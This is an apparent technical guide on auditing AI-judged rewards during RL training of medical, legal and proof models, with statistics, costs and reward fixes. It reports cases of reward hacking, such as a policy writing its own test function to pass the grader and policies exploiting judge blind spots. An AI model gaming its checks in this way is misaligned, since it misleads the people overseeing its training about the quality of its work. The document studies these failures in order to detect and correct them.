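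A high reward doesn't always have a large effect on training. Under GRPO, as calculated earlier, a false accept has the largest advantage when the judge rejects most of the other answers in its group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested whether audits should start with such groups. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems and had learned to cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. At the start, it cheated this way in about 24% of its answers. The stronger check was a complete test suite, which could be run on up to a third of the accepted answers at each step. Any cheat it caught received a penalty.

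When the audits began with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they covered groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and the audits used about twice as many checks. For a specialist panel, this suggests ranking the rewarded outputs by advantage instead of raw score before taking the top tenth. But Li and colleagues had a program they could treat as reliable and run at every step. Specialists make mistakes and can read only a few hundred outputs, so their audit can measure a problem but can't suppress it in this way.

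### Why the overall verdict comes before the rubric

Specialists who only fill in a rubric will miss whatever it leaves out. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rubric can miss. They took answers to medical questions from OpenAI's o3 model and had another AI model insert one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into a copy of each answer. An AI judge then scored both versions using the benchmark's rubric.

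On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the flawed copy. If a tie counts as half, the original won 59.9% of the time, where 50% is chance. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no difference to the score. On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, the scores distinguished the two versions hardly better than chance. That benchmark averaged 2.16 criteria per question in the study, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so its criteria were less likely to cover the fact that the error changed.

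Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked whether the errors mattered in 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about some types of error, such as wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which were among those the rubrics detected least often. The experiment shows that a physician could fill in a rubric correctly and still give a dangerous answer full marks. Because the errors were artificial, it doesn't show how often a trained policy would make them.

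An overall verdict can also test the rubric itself. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes on the same consultation and picked the best and worst before writing a rubric. An AI judge then used that rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. A developer could apply the same test to training rubrics, using answers from the current policy.

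Having experts compare answers before they see the rubric also keeps it from influencing their verdict. In *CLR-voyance*, four physicians first compared whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. They then reviewed the AI-written criteria and finally graded answers with the revised rubrics. The two physicians who worked on obesity cases considered 94.0% of the criteria relevant and reworded none. The criteria may have been good, but people may also tend to approve a plausible list when they are shown one. If these physicians had seen the list first, they might have judged the answers by it.

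### The share of rewarded outputs that experts reject

The main result of an audit is

$$\text{rejected share} = \frac{\text{rewarded outputs that experts reject}}{\text{all rewarded outputs}}$$

If the judge accepts or rejects each answer, the rewarded outputs are the accepted ones. If it gives a rubric score, they can reasonably be defined as the outputs that score above their group's average, because GRPO makes those more likely.

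Overall agreement between the judge and the experts is easier to report but can hide a bad judge. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. A judge that credited every criterion in every answer would agree with 77% of the physicians' marks, which is close to the 77.5% of cases in which the physicians were unanimous. Yet 23% of that judge's credits would be false accepts.

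Macro-F1 exposes the problem because it gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The judge that credits everything would score about 0.44, while GPT-4.1, HealthBench's actual judge, scored 0.709. In HealthBench's comparison, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a physician and the judge. (The benchmark presumably measured agreement differently, since 77.5% lies outside that range.) These results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for one physician on that set of answers. They are much weaker evidence about its grading of answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to learn what GPT-4.1 credits.

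### A worked example

Suppose the judge rewards 10,000 outputs at one checkpoint. Specialists audit 150 from the top tenth and 150 from the rest.

| Rewarded outputs | Total | Audited | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by reward | 1,000 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| The rest | 9,000 | 150 | 15 | 10% |

Specialists rejected 60 of the 300 outputs, or 20%, but that figure is too high for the checkpoint as a whole because half of the sample came from the top tenth. Each rate has to count in proportion to the outputs it represents:

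$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.12$$

So the estimate is that experts would reject 12% of the rewarded outputs, or about 1,200. The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two rates, using the same weights:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{150} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{150}} \approx 0.022$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 7.6% to 16.4%, or roughly 8% to 16%.

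Oversampling the top tenth widens the overall margin to 4.4 points, from the 3.7 that a simple random sample of 300 would give. But it narrows the margin for the top tenth's rejection rate from about 16 points to 7, because a simple random sample would contain only about 30 outputs from that group.

The difference between the two rates is the most worrying result here. If the judge's scores followed quality, the top tenth should contain the fewest rejections, but its rejection rate is three times the other rate. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The policy has probably found something that the judge overrates.

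An audit of this size can detect only large changes between checkpoints. The difference between two such audits has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a rise from 12% to 16% could be due to chance, while a rise to 20% probably isn't. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should reduce the noise. The calculations assume that the outputs are independent. If the 300 outputs were ten answers to each of 30 prompts, one misleading prompt could affect ten verdicts, and the true interval would be wider.

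### Separating the judge's errors from disagreement among specialists

The 12% treats the final verdict on each output as correct. But some of those verdicts come from a third specialist who broke a tie. The original verdicts might have looked like this:

| Rewarded outputs | Both accept | Split | Both reject | Rejected after a third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by reward | 90 | 24 | 36 | 45 |
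| The rest | 122 | 18 | 10 | 15 |

With the same weights as before, both specialists reject 8.4% of the rewarded outputs, and at least one rejects 20.8%. The outputs that both reject are the firmest evidence of errors by the judge. The specialists disagree on another 12.4%. In this example, the estimated error rate depends more on how the developer treats these split verdicts than on sampling error, so an audit should report all three figures.

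Borgohain and Mariathas found no good way to identify doubtful outputs in advance, so a developer may not be able to save money by sending only those to a second specialist. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted which HealthBench cases would split physicians with an accuracy score of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A more complex analysis of the full text did no better. Discarding the marks of the seven most extreme physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

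Better prompts could help a little more, because physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked information they needed. A developer can leave incomplete prompts out of the main audit or report them separately, but dropping them entirely would be a mistake if real users often write that way.

It also helps to check whether the judge differs from each specialist more than the specialists differ from each other. *CLR-voyance* reports a kappa of 0.42 between its judge and the clinicians, and 0.70 among the clinicians, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the paper lists the 0.42 with its results for grading answers and the 0.70 with those for reviewing the criteria. The two tasks may not be equally hard, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the judge. A clean comparison needs the specialists and the judge to give verdicts on the same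 outputs in the same form.

### What zero rejections in 100 outputs can rule out

A developer may audit 100 randomly chosen rewarded outputs and find that specialists accept them all. If the true rejection rate were 3%, a sample this clean would turn up only about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

The result therefore makes a rate above 3% unlikely. A rate of 1% is still quite possible, because at that rate 37% of samples this size would contain no rejections. Among 10,000 rewarded outputs, a rate just below 3% would mean almost 300 bad ones. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, specialists would have to accept about 3,000 outputs in a row.

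The limit of 3% applies only to the kind of output the developer sampled. If 5 of the 100 prompts concerned children, finding no rejections would still be compatible with a rejection rate of up to 45% for children. If all 100 outputs came from the top tenth by reward, the limit would not apply to the other nine-tenths. The result also becomes less reliable as training continues, because the policy can learn new behavior after the audit.

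Specialists can miss errors as well. If they notice only 70% of the bad answers, the limit rises from about 3% to just over 4%. It rises much further for a kind of error they almost always miss.

### How real audits compare

*Doctor-R1* (2025) had two licensed physicians rate a trained medical model and compared their ratings with the reward model's. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), three board-certified clinicians rated diagnostic reasoning on 50 cases without knowing which model or training method had produced it or what automatic scores it had received. They used the same six scales as the automatic evaluation, so the published protocol doesn't include a separate overall verdict.

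In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited labels for training a proof judge, not the outputs of a policy. They generated proofs with four AI models, had AI judges check each proof five times, and kept only the proofs that received the same verdict every time. They divided these proofs into slices, each with a single problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. Human annotators then checked a small sample from each slice in up to three rounds. The researchers discarded the whole slice if the AI verdicts agreed with the annotators on fewer than 75% of the sampled proofs in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

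They accepted 18 of 30 slices, with an average agreement of 94.3%. Five of the six slices written by Gemini-2.5-Flash failed, compared with one of nine written by DeepSeek-R1, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. A specialist audit could also report separate results for drug doses, emergencies and long-term conditions, as long as each group is large enough.

Yang and colleagues aimed to check at least 30 proofs per slice in this audit and calculated, with 90% confidence, that agreement was above 79.1% in a slice that barely passed. But five accepted slices had fewer than 30 checks, and the published counts suggest that the agreement rates used only 15 to 28 proofs per slice, presumably because the AI judges had not been unanimous about the others. This statistical guarantee is therefore somewhat weaker than stated.

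| Audit | Who graded | What they graded | Whose outputs | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 29,511 cases, usually two marks each | AI answers in the benchmark | Outside any training run |
| Farrow and colleagues | 12 clinical reviewers | 117 pairs with planted errors | o3 | Outside any training run |
| *From Answers to Arguments* | 3 clinicians | 50 cases | Models trained with different methods | After training |
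| Liévin and colleagues | Board-certified physicians | 97 pairs | Trained and untrained model | After training |
| *CLR-voyance* | 4 physicians | 1,000 comparisons | Trained model, its base model and two others | After training |
| Yang and colleagues | Human annotators | 30 slices | Four existing models | Before training the judge |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 3 AI models | Answers to 300 prompts | Current policy | Every 25 steps |
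| *Avalon-M1* | Automatic checks and the researchers | 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per round | Current policy | Every one to three days |

HealthBench Professional isn't in the table because its clinicians wrote criteria, which is different from checking whether a judge applies those criteria well or whether they lead to good answers.

None of the audits with human specialists followed a policy through several checkpoints against a fixed training judge. Training for DeepSeekMath-V2 came closest, since experts labelled new proofs as the policy improved, until an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The audits that Mahmoud and colleagues and *Avalon-M1* describe show that repeated audits are feasible when models or programs do most of the checking. In *Avalon-M1*, the researchers confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it. But programs that search for attempts to read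 the grader's files or copy a known solution can't recognise an unsafe treatment plan.

A developer could combine the two approaches. A model panel could grade a few hundred outputs at every checkpoint, and specialists could grade a sample at the start, whenever the panel's results change sharply, and before the developer chooses a final checkpoint. Specialists should also read some outputs that both the panel and the training judge accept. Otherwise, the audit would miss the errors that all the AI judges share.

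*CLR-voyance* shows that a single strong model can be a misleading judge. It compared the judgments of five AI models with those of physicians on the same pairs of answers. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians least, and whenever one of the two answers was its own, it chose that answer.

### Comparing the trained and untrained models in pairs

The share of rejected answers can stay flat while answers get worse, for example if they become long and repetitive but remain acceptable. Side-by-side comparisons detect this better, but they can't replace verdicts on single answers, because the better of two answers may still be unsafe.

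A comparison doesn't need many cases if the difference is large. Physicians in the trial by Liévin and colleagues preferred the trained model in 85 of 97 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%. If the true preference were close to even, the margin of error with 97 cases would be about 10 points either way, too wide to detect a slight decline.

It is also hard to hide which model wrote which answer. In the medical experiments on rubric training, answers often became two to four times as long, so a specialist would soon recognise the trained model. A developer can ask the specialists at the end to guess which answers came from that model. If they guess well, the comparison wasn't truly blind, and their opinion of one model may have influenced later verdicts.

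### Cost

Yang and colleagues report that their audit took less than 100 hours, and they estimate that checking every example by hand would have taken at least 1,200. They based the estimate on a test in which four undergraduates spent about 90 hours labelling 864 proofs. Each proof got two labels, and a third if those disagreed. The researchers then assumed that labelling could take about half that time.

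The comparison overstates the audit's saving, because 5,828 of the 20,904 training examples came from human sources or were deliberately worthless answers, and didn't need this kind of check. At the assumed rate of 50 hours per thousand, checking the remaining 15,076 would take about 750 hours, at least 7.5 times as long as the audit. But with 94.3% agreement, several hundred of the accepted labels are probably wrong, and an audit by slice doesn't identify them.

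Auditing a policy is cheaper than labelling a training set because an audit only has to estimate a rate. Grading 300 proofs at the undergraduates' pace would take about 31 hours. Lawyers or physicians cost far more. The lawyers who tested the Korean legal rubrics cost about $54 per answer, including marks from both groups, so 300 answers would cost about $16,000 for each checkpoint. Auditing the untrained model and three checkpoints would cost about $65,000 before adjudication. If that is too expensive, auditing fewer checkpoints is better than dropping the second specialist, because with only one specialist's verdict per answer, there is no way to tell the judge's errors from ordinary disagreement between specialists.

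### Choosing the right specialists

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they graded cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

The physician comparisons in *CLR-voyance* provide a clearer reason to match specialists to cases. Two orthopaedic surgeons compared answers on spine cases, and two family-medicine clinicians compared answers on obesity cases. The surgeons preferred the trained model to its base model in 89.5% of comparisons, and the family-medicine clinicians did in 62.7%. The surgeons preferred the trained model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, but the family-medicine clinicians did in 48.0%.

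Their comments suggest why. The trained model wrote far longer answers than GPT-5, about 8,300 characters compared with 3,000. The two surgeons valued exhaustive lists because missing something could be negligent. The two family-medicine clinicians wanted the answer first and considered extensive testing a poor use of limited resources. The two pairs would therefore disagree about whether a reward for completeness was well designed. Averaging their preferences would hide the need to choose whom the model should serve.

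Because each specialty had two physicians, the results may also reflect personal taste. The 95% interval for the surgeons' preference over the base model runs from 82% to 94%, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of cases. Two other surgeons might give a result well outside it. To draw conclusions about a profession and not just the panel, a developer needs more specialists, even if each one grades fewer outputs.

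### Fatigue and fluent text

Specialists who read hundreds of long answers will get tired and may read later ones less carefully. Randomising the order, as *From Answers to Arguments* did, keeps fatigue from favouring one model or checkpoint, but it doesn't prevent missed errors. Short sessions help, and a developer can check each specialist's consistency by showing them a few outputs twice.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to see. Yang and colleagues found that when an AI model introduced a mistake while rewriting a correct proof, the mistake was often subtle and hidden among long stretches of correct reasoning. In the strict proof-checking tests described earlier, AI judges found critical errors in 27 proofs that human graders had given full marks. A specialist can therefore accept a wrong answer, especially if the policy has learned to sound convincing.

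A developer can measure how much the specialists miss by planting known errors in some of the answers, as Farrow and colleagues did to test rubrics. Another specialist should first confirm that each planted error matters. If the panel catches 80% of them and all its rejections are justified, a 12% rejection rate suggests that about 15% of answers should be rejected. This correction is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own. Spreading the planted errors across the sessions also shows whether specialists miss more as they go on.

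Checking individual claims can help catch errors that readers miss. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the original answer and the flawed copy received the same rubric score. They had an AI system split each answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. The planted error appeared among the listed claims for 88.7% of the flawed copies, and the search found no support for 87.5% of these errors, so the system caught about 78% of all planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. Specialists could use such a list to revise their overall verdict after giving it, with both versions recorded. If they saw the list earlier, a wrong flag might lead them to reject a good answer.

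## Changing the reward after specialists overrule the judge

An audit gives the developer a set of rewarded outputs that specialists rejected, with the specialists' reasons and their marks on each criterion. These records usually show what to fix. If the judge credited criteria that the specialists marked as unmet, the problem is in the judge. If the specialists agree with all of the judge's marks and still reject the answer, the problem is in the rubric or in how the reward adds up its criteria.

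| What the audit shows | Change |
|---|---|
| Specialists mark credited criteria as unmet | Replace or retrain the judge, or make it check that the required content is present |
| Specialists agree with the marks but reject the answer | Add criteria based on their objections, or change how the criteria combine |
| Rejections cluster in one kind of task | Withhold the AI reward there and send those cases to specialists |
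| The rejected share has risen since an earlier checkpoint | Return to that checkpoint before training with the changed reward |

### Replacing or retraining the judge

The audited outputs are useful for testing candidate judges because they come from the current policy and have expert verdicts. But the test favours any new judge over the old one, because the audit mostly covers outputs that the old judge rewarded. It contains many of the old judge's false accepts and few of the mistakes that only the new judge would make. Specialists should also grade some outputs that the new judge accepts and the old one rejected.

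The same labels can retrain the existing judge. If specialists mark 300 audited answers on ten criteria each, they provide 3,000 labels, although labels on the same answer are related. The developer should hold out all the answers to some prompts to test the retrained judge. Meta-verification and unanimous checking can make a judge of proofs stricter without new labels for every output.

### Checking that the required content is present

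Asking a judge a narrower question sometimes stops it from crediting missing content. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

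To measure this failure, researchers took 1,000 answers that had passed during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1% of its credits and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. A developer can run this test before training, but a specialist should check some of the deletions, because any required content GPT-5.5 missed would make the judges look worse than they are.

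MetaRubric's judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, and the credit is the lowest of them:

$$\rho = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. If the criterion asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, "Paracetamol is the safer choice" should get zero for coverage and therefore no credit. An answer that gives the wrong dose meets the coverage requirement but fails on satisfaction.

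One judge gives all three scores, so a judge that hallucinates a missing dose may also report it as present. Fan and Yoon therefore add a second reward for most of their tasks. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, and the policy's reward is higher when the reader answers correctly.

The strongest evidence for MetaRubric comes from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions that experts have labelled yes, no or maybe. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% after ordinary GRPO and 78.4% with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, which changes the optimiser but not the rubric, reached 76.6%. The expert labels cover only the final answer, so they don't show whether a specialist would accept the explanation.

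With GPT-5.5 as the grader, the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard rose from 10.6 with GRPO to 13.0 with MetaRubric, while Dr. GRPO reached 13.3. Removing the checks for coverage and support from the full method lowered the score by 1.2 points. But when Fan and Yoon kept these checks and froze the rubric's wording and weights, the score was only about 9.9, below GRPO. Each setting was run only once, so these differences are uncertain, but they give little reason to expect much from the checks alone.

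### Rewording criteria and adding new ones

MetaRubric also revises the rubric between stages of training. A model reads recent answers and proposes clearer wording, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts a revision if it improves agreement with a reference panel by more than 0.02 on held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within a limit of about 20%.

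In the published HealthBench configuration, GPT-5.4-mini is the training judge, proposes and reviews the revisions, and supplies the panel's verdicts, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass every check. A developer with audit data can use the specialists' marks as the reference instead.

MetaRubric is designed to keep the original requirements when it rewords them, so it can't add a missing one. The developer has to get new requirements from the specialists' objections. An objection to one answer, such as "never mentions potassium", has to be turned into a more general criterion, such as "If the answer recommends bicarbonate, it says to monitor potassium." The new criterion should fail most answers that specialists rejected for this reason and pass most that they accepted.

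The judge also needs testing on the new criterion, because it may deny credit that an answer deserves, as often happened with the criterion added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. If the rubric already contains the critical point but credit for other criteria outweighs it, grouped criteria with failure clauses fix the problem more directly than adding a new one.

### Making credit depend on prerequisites

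Some parts of an answer deserve credit only if another part is right. Suppose a legal rubric gives 5 points for naming the correct limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a claim) and 4 points for using it to work out the filing deadline. An answer that starts from the wrong period can still earn most of the 4 points for a neat calculation.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces such credit. Before training, a model marks which criteria depend on others. During training, the judge's score $p_i$ for a criterion becomes

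$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product covers the prerequisites $j$ of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if a prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge scores the limitation period at 0.1 and the deadline at 0.9, and the prerequisite is strong, the deadline's score drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. It then earns 1.0 point instead of 3.6.

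The main gains are in scores given by AI judges. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, GEAR raised the average score over three runs from 68.4 to 75.2 on PLawBench, a legal benchmark, and from 56.7 to 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations. The judge that gave these scores came from the same model family as the training judge, but the gains on both benchmarks were similar when Gemini and GPT-4.1 did the scoring.

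A stricter version that removed all dependent credit when a prerequisite failed scored 65.0 and 54.6, worse than the weighted sum. Under this rule, a good answer can lose credit on several criteria because the judge got one prerequisite wrong. GEAR has a milder form of this problem. It kept only 27% of the dependent credit where the AI judge considered both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion met, compared with 65% on cases that people had labelled.

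People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't tied. Lv and colleagues note that this measures how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether domain experts would find them correct. GEAR can't recover a criterion that the rubric omits.

### Omitting criteria at random

If the same criteria earn points at every step, the policy can learn one template that satisfies them on many prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make this harder by leaving out a random part of each rubric at each step:

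$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's mark on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. Every answer in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they did not use in training, scored the policy on HealthBench Hard.

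| Criteria omitted | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Randomly omitting criteria reduced the later decline but hardly changed the best score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than the average late checkpoint with omission. In science, omitting half the criteria raised the late average from 50.4 to 57.4, still 12 points below that run's own peak. Each setting had one run, and AI judges gave all the scores.

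Near-duplicate criteria make random omission less effective. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being omitted, both are omitted only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by omitting similar criteria together. In medicine, it would also make sense to always keep the most important criteria, because otherwise an emergency referral would earn no reward in half of the training steps.

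### Withholding the AI reward from one kind of task

If rejections cluster in one area, such as drug doses for children, the developer can remove those prompts from AI-judged training and keep the rest. Specialists can rarely grade every answer to the removed prompts themselves, because at the $54 per answer paid in the Korean legal study, a single group of sixteen answers would cost about $860. They can instead write or correct a few hundred answers for the policy to imitate, and a program can check any part with a definite result, such as the arithmetic of a dose.

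The policy can still get worse at tasks it no longer trains on, because all tasks share the same weights. Later audits should therefore still include prompts from those tasks.

### Correcting the reward with a limited number of expert labels

Specialists' verdicts can also correct the policy's updates directly. Moya and colleagues, who proved that training records alone can't reveal accepted errors, show how to use verdicts on a sample of accepted outputs. Let $g_R$ be the direction in which the ordinary reward moves the policy's weights, and $p_H$ the share of all outputs that are accepted errors. The corrected direction is

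$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{g_R\, g_R^\top}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla p_H$ points in the direction that would increase accepted errors fastest, and subtracting it counteracts that increase with a strength set by $\lambda$. Correct answers and accepted errors often have much in common, so subtracting the whole gradient could suppress both. The projection $P_\perp$ removes the part of the correction that would change how often the judge accepts an output. At that point in training, acceptance then grows as fast as it would without the correction, and any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

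Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for an update that reduces accepted errors without reducing correct outputs. If the specialists' verdicts cover all the accepted errors, the update achieves this when

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H\rVert^2 > \nabla p_H^\top g_R$$

The left side is the rate at which the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is the rate at which the ordinary reward increases them.

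#### Making a sample stand for the rest

Specialists read only some accepted outputs, so each error they find has to represent others. If an output has a probability $\rho$ of entering the audit, it counts $1/\rho$ times. In the earlier audit example, a rejection from the top tenth therefore counts as 6.7 outputs and one from the rest as 60. The correction applies these weights to the gradient:

$$\nabla p_H \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected by experts}} \frac{s_i}{\rho_i}$$

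where $n$ is the number of outputs the policy wrote, including those the judge refused, and $s_i$ is the direction that makes output $i$ more likely. The estimate is right on average, but a few outputs with large weights can make it erratic.

#### The experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The judge was a program that checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint in which only that pair was correct, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Another program supplied the true verdicts in place of specialists.

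| | Correct labels used | Accepted by the judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, every accepted output audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

These are averages over five runs. The projection made the policy improve sooner, but it wasn't essential. Without it, the policy finished at 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited.

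The small number of labels is encouraging, but the task was unusually favourable. The policy could copy the hint on every prompt, so nearly every label could help correct that same error, whereas a medical policy may make dozens of unrelated errors. The correction also needs verdicts on the current policy's outputs before each update. Training would have to pause while specialists labelled each batch, so retraining the judge on their verdicts will often be more practical.

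#### What the correction cannot recover

The correction can't reliably remove errors that specialists never audit. If they see no answers about pregnancy, their verdicts will reduce errors on that topic only if those errors resemble ones they have seen. Wrong verdicts can also make the policy worse. In the experiment, the correction was at least as large as the ordinary training step, and when specialists audited a quarter of the answers, it was based on fewer than four labels per round, so a single mistaken rejection could have pushed the policy away from a good answer.

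The audit covers only outputs that the judge accepted, so it also misses correct answers that the judge rejected. These rejections can lower the total share of correct answers even while accepted errors become rarer.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Changing the reward may not remove a fault that the policy has already learned. GRPO compares answers within a group, so each group needs at least one answer without the fault for the new reward to favour. If 99% of answers have the fault, only 15% of groups of sixteen contain such an answer. At an earlier checkpoint where 40% of answers have the fault, practically every group contains one.

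The developer should return to the last checkpoint before specialists began rejecting a larger share of answers. The training reward is a poor guide for finding that checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without random omission, the score Claude gave the answers peaked around step 240 and fell over the next 360 steps, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising. A panel of models can narrow the search to two or three saved checkpoints for specialists to audit.

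Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards whatever the policy has correctly learned since. If the fault is still rare and the changed judge detects it, continuing from the current checkpoint may be better. Training again from the earlier checkpoint with the same reward will probably produce the same fault.

### Why old labels stop being enough

Once the reward changes, the policy starts to write different outputs, so the old labels may describe answers it no longer gives. Testing a new judge on previously rejected outputs therefore shows only whether it can detect the old faults. Audit corrections go out of date for the same reason. Moya and colleagues warn that a direction that reduces errors for one policy can weaken or reverse as training changes the policy.

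One of Fan and Yoon's experiments suggests that revised rubrics also suit a particular stage of training. They retrained Qwen3-4B from scratch with MetaRubric's final rubric, without revising it further. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. These are single runs, but a rubric revised for a later checkpoint may work poorly when training restarts from an earlier one.

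### From one audit to the next

Suppose the audit that found a 12% rejected share took place at step 200 of medical training, and an audit of the same size at step 100 found 4%. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the policy has probably got worse. The developer sorts the 60 rejections from step 200 by cause and weights them as before.

| Reason for rejection | Top tenth | The rest | Estimated share of rewarded outputs |
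|---|---|---|---|
| The judge credited advice that the answer doesn't contain | 27 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Urgent advice comes too late, and no criterion covers this | 12 | 4 | 3.2% |
| Wrong dose for a child | 6 | 6 | 4.0% |
| **Total** | **45** | **15** | **12.0%** |

Wrong doses for children account for a fifth of the rejections but a third of the estimated bad outputs, because half of these errors come from the lightly sampled group. The developer returns to step 100, uses a judge that makes fewer false accepts on both the audited answers and a fresh sample, adds a criterion that urgent advice must come first, and stops using AI reward for children's doses. Specialists write model answers for those cases instead.

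The new judge denies reward to 52 of the 60 outputs that specialists rejected, which is promising but doesn't show what the policy will write next. The developer therefore trains for another 100 steps and has specialists audit 300 rewarded outputs on new prompts, half of them again from the top tenth. The specialists also read more unrewarded outputs than last time, in case the stricter judge now turns down good answers.

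This time they reject 9 of the 150 outputs from the top tenth and 6 of the 150 from the rest. The estimated share of rejected outputs is 4.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7%. That is nearly 8 points lower than in the first audit at step 200. The drop is again larger than its margin of error of about 5 points, so the developer keeps the new judge.

But eight of the 15 rejected answers have a new fault. They tell people with minor complaints to go to an emergency department. The policy has learned to open with urgent advice whether or not the patient needs it, because that satisfies the new criterion. Only an estimated 2% or so of rewarded outputs have this fault, so most groups still contain answers without it, and training can continue from the current checkpoint. Before continuing, the developer changes the criterion to require urgent advice first when the symptoms call for it and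 to penalise needless referrals. The next audit comes after 50 steps instead of 100, because five of the eight faulty answers were among the highest-scoring outputs.
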